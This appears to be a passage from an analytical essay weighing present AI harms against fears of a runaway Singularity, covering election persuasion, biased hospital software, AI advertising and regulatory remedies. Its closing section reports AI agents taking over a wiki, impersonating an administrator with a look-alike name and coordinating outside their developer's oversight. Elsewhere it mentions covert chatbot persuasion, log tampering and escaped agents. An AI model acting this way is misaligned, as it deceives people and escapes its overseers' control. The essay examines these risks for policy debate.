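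The contrast between 1 point and 21 points is a little unfair, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. If that effect faded as much as AI's effect did in the British experiments, only about 3 points would remain several months later. This is a rough comparison between two different studies, but it suggests that survey experiments overstate the effect AI would have on election day.

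Covert persuasion could still matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If 10 million people vote, half of them use the same chatbot, and it moves 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, 50,000 voters switch and the margin changes by 100,000 votes. Persuading voters would probably be harder than this example assumes, because people hold firmer views about candidates than about basic income. People also seldom ask chatbots about elections. In the last week of September 2026, only about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

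A more determined company might do better, because the chatbot in the experiment was told to be subtle and the researchers changed only its instructions, not its training. But pushing harder is also easier to spot, as it was in May 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

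Some AI can already out-argue experts in text. That a chatbot company will secretly decide an election is still only a forecast, and the best field experiment so far suggests this would be difficult. If it happened, it would deceive voters and weaken one of the main ways people control their governments.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Political groups are already using AI in paid advertising. Nieman Lab (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, citing the journalism institute Poynter, that spending on such ads in the November midterm elections was over 3,000 times as high as in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple is so large mainly because 2024 spending was low; it implies a figure of only about $60,000 for that year.

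By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. More than 70% did not disclose their use of AI. Some ads only used AI images in place of stock footage, but one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue.

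AI advertising is already in use and growing very fast, but spending figures don't measure how many voters it has persuaded. Velez and colleagues point out that ordinary campaign ads have only small effects on how people feel about candidates, and cheaper production doesn't by itself make an ad more convincing. A faked speech still harms the candidate and anyone it fools. Fakes could also contribute to a slower harm if voters became so used to them that they stopped believing real recordings, but these figures can't show whether that is happening.

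### Biased automated decisions

One of the best-documented cases of bias comes from software that American hospitals used to pick out patients for extra care. The software scored each patient, and those in the top 3% qualified automatically. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients at that cut-off had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

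The software did not use patients' race. Its designers had trained it to predict how much each patient's treatment would cost, reasonably assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill White patients, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. The software therefore underestimated the needs of people who had received too little care. The researchers calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

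This is a small, real example of the problem Christiano described, in which a system pursues something easy to measure rather than what people want. It was also a problem people could fix. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to make the system predict a mix of health and cost instead, they reduced the bias by 84%.

A patient who misses out on care is harmed whether or not AI ever becomes superintelligent. A single study of older, simpler software can't show whether this kind of harm is growing. The case also doesn't show people losing control, because the hospital and the manufacturer could change the software once they understood the mistake. But outsiders found the fault only because they had access to the patients' records and scores. If institutions relied on decisions that nobody outside could examine, cases like this would become a step towards a wider loss of influence.

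### Who gets the money and the influence?

Dubhashi and Lappin also warned, following Brynjolfsson and McAfee, that automation would greatly widen the wealth gap between the people who design, sell and own AI systems and everyone else. We can measure some of the money going to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in over $100 billion a year, so a great deal of money is flowing through very few companies. But that figure is revenue rather than profit, and AI companies spend enormous sums on chips. We also can't tell from revenue whether everyone else has become poorer.

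The American payroll data are little help with this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found hardly any difference in base pay growth between more and less exposed jobs. That is mildly reassuring about wages, but base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, through which the best-paid employees would receive much of their gains. Payroll records also can't show how much richer a company's owners have become.

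According to Genre and Parpais, French firms expect AI to make them more productive over the next three years, but they do not expect to cut their prices significantly. Suppose a product sells for €100 and costs €90 to make. If AI lowers the cost to €80 and the price stays the same, the profit doubles from €10 to €20. The owners keep all of the extra €10 unless workers claim some of it through higher wages or competitors force the price down. The firms could be wrong, however, about both their productivity and their competitors.

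Political influence is harder still to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two ways persuasive AI could concentrate it. Rich companies, campaigns and governments could buy the most capable systems and use them in place of human persuaders. Or AI companies could decide which positions their systems argue for, which would give them influence even if everybody had equal access. The technology might instead spread influence more widely, for example by giving a small charity as good an advocate as a large corporation could hire. All of these outcomes are projections, because the experiments measured how persuasive AI is but not who gains power from it.

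AI revenue is already concentrated and becoming more so, but the concentration of wealth and political power because of AI is still mostly a forecast. Concentrated wealth and power may be the danger that matters most for wider loss of influence. A country can help young people who lose out on jobs, and regulators can order a hospital to correct its software, but both remedies depend on governments that still answer to the public.

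### Forecasts of ordinary harm can fail too

Dubhashi and Lappin set a standard for warnings about superintelligence: a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of its cause. Few warnings about nearer-term harm meet it. Researchers can explain exactly why the hospital software was biased, but studying one system doesn't estimate the risk from others. The jobs forecast gave only an upper limit, and economists still disagree about how much of the present hiring gap AI has caused.

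Critics of the Singularity also rely on a chain of steps when they argue that today's harms will grow into something much worse. For job losses to weaken people's bargaining power in general, the gap would have to spread from young workers to experienced ones, and the new jobs would have to be too few or too poor to replace the old ones. Each step is plausible, but so were several steps in the argument for an intelligence explosion. Velez and colleagues showed how easily a plausible step can fail. They chose a topic for its many openings, but their chatbot still couldn't find a natural way to mention it to four in ten users.

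Treating the reassuring results as permanent would be just as careless. The sceptics of 2017 wrongly assumed that AI would keep the weaknesses it had then. The payroll data end in June 2026 and mostly record the effects of AI that was less capable than today's. Covert persuasion may also become easier if people start asking chatbots for political advice as routinely as they now ask for help with an email.

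## Does talk of a Singularity crowd out present dangers?

Warnings about runaway AI do not seem to make the public worry less about the harm AI already does. They may still draw money, legislation and news coverage away from that harm, but there is much less evidence on this. People who fear runaway AI and people who fear today's abuses want many of the same policies. They disagree mainly about pausing AI development and about who may hold powerful models.

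### The charge of distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a letter asking for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written that paper, objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* that the letter dealt with imaginary "powerful digital minds" and with none of the harm already under way. They listed exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of digital minds hides the responsibility of the companies that build the systems.

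Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) quotes Margaret Mitchell, one of those experts: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, sets out the argument about priorities in more detail. It criticises longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose one policy would certainly save 10,000 people, while another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If a trillion people might live in the future, the second policy saves a million lives on average, far more than the first. If the imagined future is large enough, this calculation can outweigh almost any present harm, using probabilities that nobody has measured.

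This is a good objection to longtermist arithmetic, but many people who fear losing control of AI don't need it. If AI had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive today, the expected death toll would be eight million, without counting future generations. The probability would still be a guess, as Müller and Spielkamp complain, but the case for taking the risk seriously would not depend on the far future.

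Critics argue that extinction is a convenient risk for AI companies to discuss. The companies keep profiting unless AI escapes control, at which point profits no longer matter. A company can therefore look responsible by funding research on superintelligence while avoiding blame for what its products do now.

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", took the criticism further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), written with the philosopher Émile Torres. The paper traces the race for general AI to a group of overlapping ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and accuses the movement of using the language of safety to evade accountability. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. Even if the history is right, we can't infer from it whether self-improvement would run away, because a forecast can be correct whatever the forecaster's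 ideology.

Their engineering argument is stronger. Gebru and Torres point out that nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose. Engineers can compare a hospital program's predictions with what later happens to the patients, but no list of tests covers a machine meant to do anything. They recommend building AI for defined tasks. That would also reduce the danger of runaway AI, though the leading companies would have to give up their main goal.

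### Do warnings of extinction make people worry less about bias?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 people each from Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in subject. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

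The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Question about immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
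| How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How much would they matter? (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers, the fall of 0.42, is negative. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses at once, which makes chance findings more likely, and after they corrected for this the fall narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger June experiment. The rise of 0.18 passed the corrected test, which gives a little support to the view in the LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that one worry about AI tends to go along with others. In June, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

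These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract people from bias or job losses. They can't show what years of such headlines would do, and they don't measure how institutions behave. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a charity can't spend the same dollar on two of them. A newspaper story about extinction also takes up space that an editor could have given to biased software. The experiments didn't measure the effect of that lost coverage, because their control group read nothing. Hoes was careful to say in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

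### Budgets, laws and newsrooms

Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That is a lot for a campaign group or university department, but tiny beside the revenue of the leading AI companies. To prove that this money crowded out work on present harms, critics would have to know what the donors would otherwise have funded. Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis helped move charitable giving away from global health and development. If so, the main losers may have been poor people who needed medicine rather than researchers studying biased algorithms. That would be a serious harm, but not the one critics of AI usually have in mind.

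The evidence about legislation mostly concerns access to lawmakers. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp call this a direct channel of influence, which it probably was, but they don't identify a law on present harm that failed because of it.

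Existential risk is now discussed at the highest levels of government. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) notes that it came up in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In September 2026, heads of state jointly called for control of the most advanced models. But a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* That article also criticises both sides of the argument for overlooking the global South, including Kenya, where misinformation had already done damage before language models arrived.

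Hoes and Gilardi cite research finding that alarmist British news coverage of AI often took up existential themes. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. But coverage of AI as a whole was growing, so editors could have added doomsday stories without dropping others. Researchers could check by counting stories about bias, surveillance and working conditions before and after events such as the 2023 letter.

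Warnings about a Singularity do little to distract the public from present dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. Concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who fear a Singularity therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harm too.

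### Is the Singularity an advertisement?

Forecasts of godlike machines could also help the companies that build them, because investors may be drawn to a product described as powerful enough that it might end the world. On 17 November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) set the company's claims beside its hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but Salvaggio noted that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic had removed much of the best evidence from METR's report.

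Salvaggio argues, mainly on technical grounds, that recent progress in code and mathematics doesn't mean models are getting better at the other things research requires. Much of that progress comes from companies training models by rewarding them for answers that a computer can check. Copies of one model also share the same training, so a system that learns only from itself may make no progress. In the study Salvaggio relies on, agents worked on questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

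That study covered only two questions, but its findings are consistent with other evidence that AI is better at carrying out research than at directing it. This is a reason to doubt a runaway, but it isn't evidence that anyone invented the idea to sell shares. Salvaggio also slightly overstates the other side's position by citing only the early end of Patel's forecast.

Other observers see mixed motives. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account of self-improvement. It also quotes an analyst who noticed that the latest very large investments in AI startups had gone to those working on self-improvement, so the idea clearly helps to raise money.

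But many of the people who talk most about a runaway want to stop companies from attempting one. In September, Brakel (2026) answered the heads of state on behalf of the Future of Life Institute with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. On 18 November, the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company just as it was selling itself to investors. Such criticism is unlikely to be meant as advertising, though a company might still gain from a general sense that its technology is immensely powerful, even when the people spreading it are hostile.

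Even if talk of a Singularity serves as advertising for AI companies, a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. Drug companies also have a motive to exaggerate, so regulators demand trials and inspect the data. The advertising charge is therefore a good argument for letting outsiders check what AI companies say, which many people who fear runaway AI also want.

### Build defences or limit the technology?

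Thorstad argues that if the singularity hypothesis is improbable, windfall clauses and research to prevent existential catastrophe become less urgent. Windfall clauses would bind AI companies to share any profits above a very high level. He still thinks they are important, but sees less need for the "herculean efforts" that runaway profits would justify. As for the research, if the danger is distant, safety methods designed for today's AI may be useless for later systems, just as methods for older rule-based programs would do little for today's neural networks. Later generations might also be better placed to do this research, because they might be richer and better informed, with fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

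Waiting makes sense only if the danger is distant. Thorstad wrote before AI took over much of the coding at leading companies, and a threat that arises without an intelligence explosion could still arrive soon. Salib (2026), also a sceptic, draws a different conclusion in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He thinks his arguments should lower estimates of existential risk but still supports careful regulation, because even AI that never improves itself could cause harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic.

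Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They oppose nonproliferation, which means restricting who can obtain powerful AI. Their follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint.

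Suppose a ban keeps a dangerous model from 95% of the criminals who want it, and there are no other defences. One in twenty can still attack. If there is instead no ban, but attackers must get past three defences that each stop 80% of attempts, fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeds (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). That figure assumes the defences fail independently, and relying on them assumes society can survive the attacks that get through. It can survive some voice fraud, so a bank that calls customers back before moving money is a good defence. Even one engineered pandemic might be too many, which is a reason to want both the ban and the defences.

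Narayanan and Kapoor also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires them to get better at ordinary policymaking across many departments, and politicians find it easier to justify a dramatic intervention against a few AI companies. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may have to resort to more burdensome and less effective measures later. A legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review that their case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs.

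Chan and colleagues start from the possibility that AI research will become too fast for ordinary policymaking. They include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. They want governments to require standard reports on how much research AI is doing, how fast models are improving, and what has gone wrong inside the companies. Existing reporting rules miss much of this because companies use their newest systems internally first. Auditors could work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Companies with the most capable research systems would have the strongest duties, and governments would prepare limits in advance and impose them if the evidence justified it.

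The two approaches overlap. Chan and colleagues also want forms of resilience, including better medical defences and AI tools that citizens can use to expose unlawful uses of AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his framework holds unless something such as recursive self-improvement causes a discontinuity, a possibility he says people should take seriously. He also favours regulating fully closed-loop self-improvement, so he and Chan's group might agree on much of a rule that applied only to research with no effective human oversight.

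### Where the remedies meet and where they collide

| Measure | Effect on present harm | Effect on the danger of a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | People learn when media are synthetic and what data a system learned from | Governments learn how much research AI is doing |
| **Incident reporting** | Victims find out who is responsible | Regulators hear about failures of control inside companies |
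| **Outside audits** | Auditors can find unfair treatment of patients, workers or applicants | Auditors can test models before companies use them for research |
| **Open release of models** | More people can build defences, but so can more fraudsters build fakes | Nobody can recall the copies |
| **Pause in development** | Existing systems keep running | Researchers get time to find and fix faults |
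| **A few licensed developers** | Wealth and power become more concentrated | Inspectors have fewer places to watch, but one developer could dominate |

Even disclosure can cause conflict, because its supporters want to inform different people. Gebru and colleagues want companies to publish their training data and model designs. Someone worried about an AI race might prefer to show the designs only to a regulator, since rivals could use them to go faster. Anthropic redacted METR's report for that reason. A workable law could make information about data and synthetic media public while keeping research methods confidential.

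Audits need a similar division. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even well-run tests of a model are not enough to prevent harm where people use it. Laboratory tests for deception would not have found the bias in the hospital software, and auditors could not use hospital records to detect an agent tampering with its logs.

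The conflict over open release is harder to settle. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with enough computers can run it or remove its safeguards. But open release also lets universities, small firms and poorer countries study and use AI without a large company's permission. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that spreading AI more widely could help preserve checks on power. The risk depends on the model, so a government could reasonably permit the release of one that helps people write software and restrict one that helps them design viruses.

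Pauses and licences could also create the concentrated power that both camps fear. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse a badly designed mechanism to slow down every company except a favourite. Independent courts and published criteria would make that harder, but one company might still gain a permanent lead if a pause were enforced only against its rivals.

### One reporting rule, seen from both sides

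*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, September 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. From 26 May, they made some of their edits under an administrator's name. One account imitated the name by replacing a Latin "e" with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. OpenAI apparently knew about the incident for months before disclosing it. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because calling software rogue treats it as a person and obscures the real issues. Gebru and colleagues would share this objection.

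Suppose the law required companies to report, within fifteen days, any case in which their AI entered a system without permission or impersonated someone. If a company's AI agents did this on a wiki, the main benefit for a person concerned with present harm is that the wiki's owner would learn what had happened and which company to hold responsible. The administrator could also warn other users that some edits were fake. These benefits don't depend on whether the agents might one day become superintelligent.

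A person worried about losing control would learn from the same report that agents had coordinated outside their developer's systems and disguised themselves. If OpenAI had noticed this behaviour at once, the report would have been due by 10 June, before the Hugging Face break-in in July. A regulator could then have told every company to look for similar behaviour. Early notice would matter even more if AI research sped up.

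The two sides would still disagree about what companies must report. The law would need to cover both harm and failures of control, because an agent that tries to escape and fails may harm nobody, and the biased hospital software caused harm while doing what its designers intended.

An office that handles both unfair decisions and escaped agents would need enough investigators for both. Suppose it has twenty investigators and receives 1,000 complaints a year about unfair decisions and five reports of escaped agents. If each escape occupies two investigators full-time, the remaining ten must handle 100 complaints each instead of 50. Fear of a runaway would then take attention away from present harm. Legislators could prevent this by giving the two kinds of case separate budgets.
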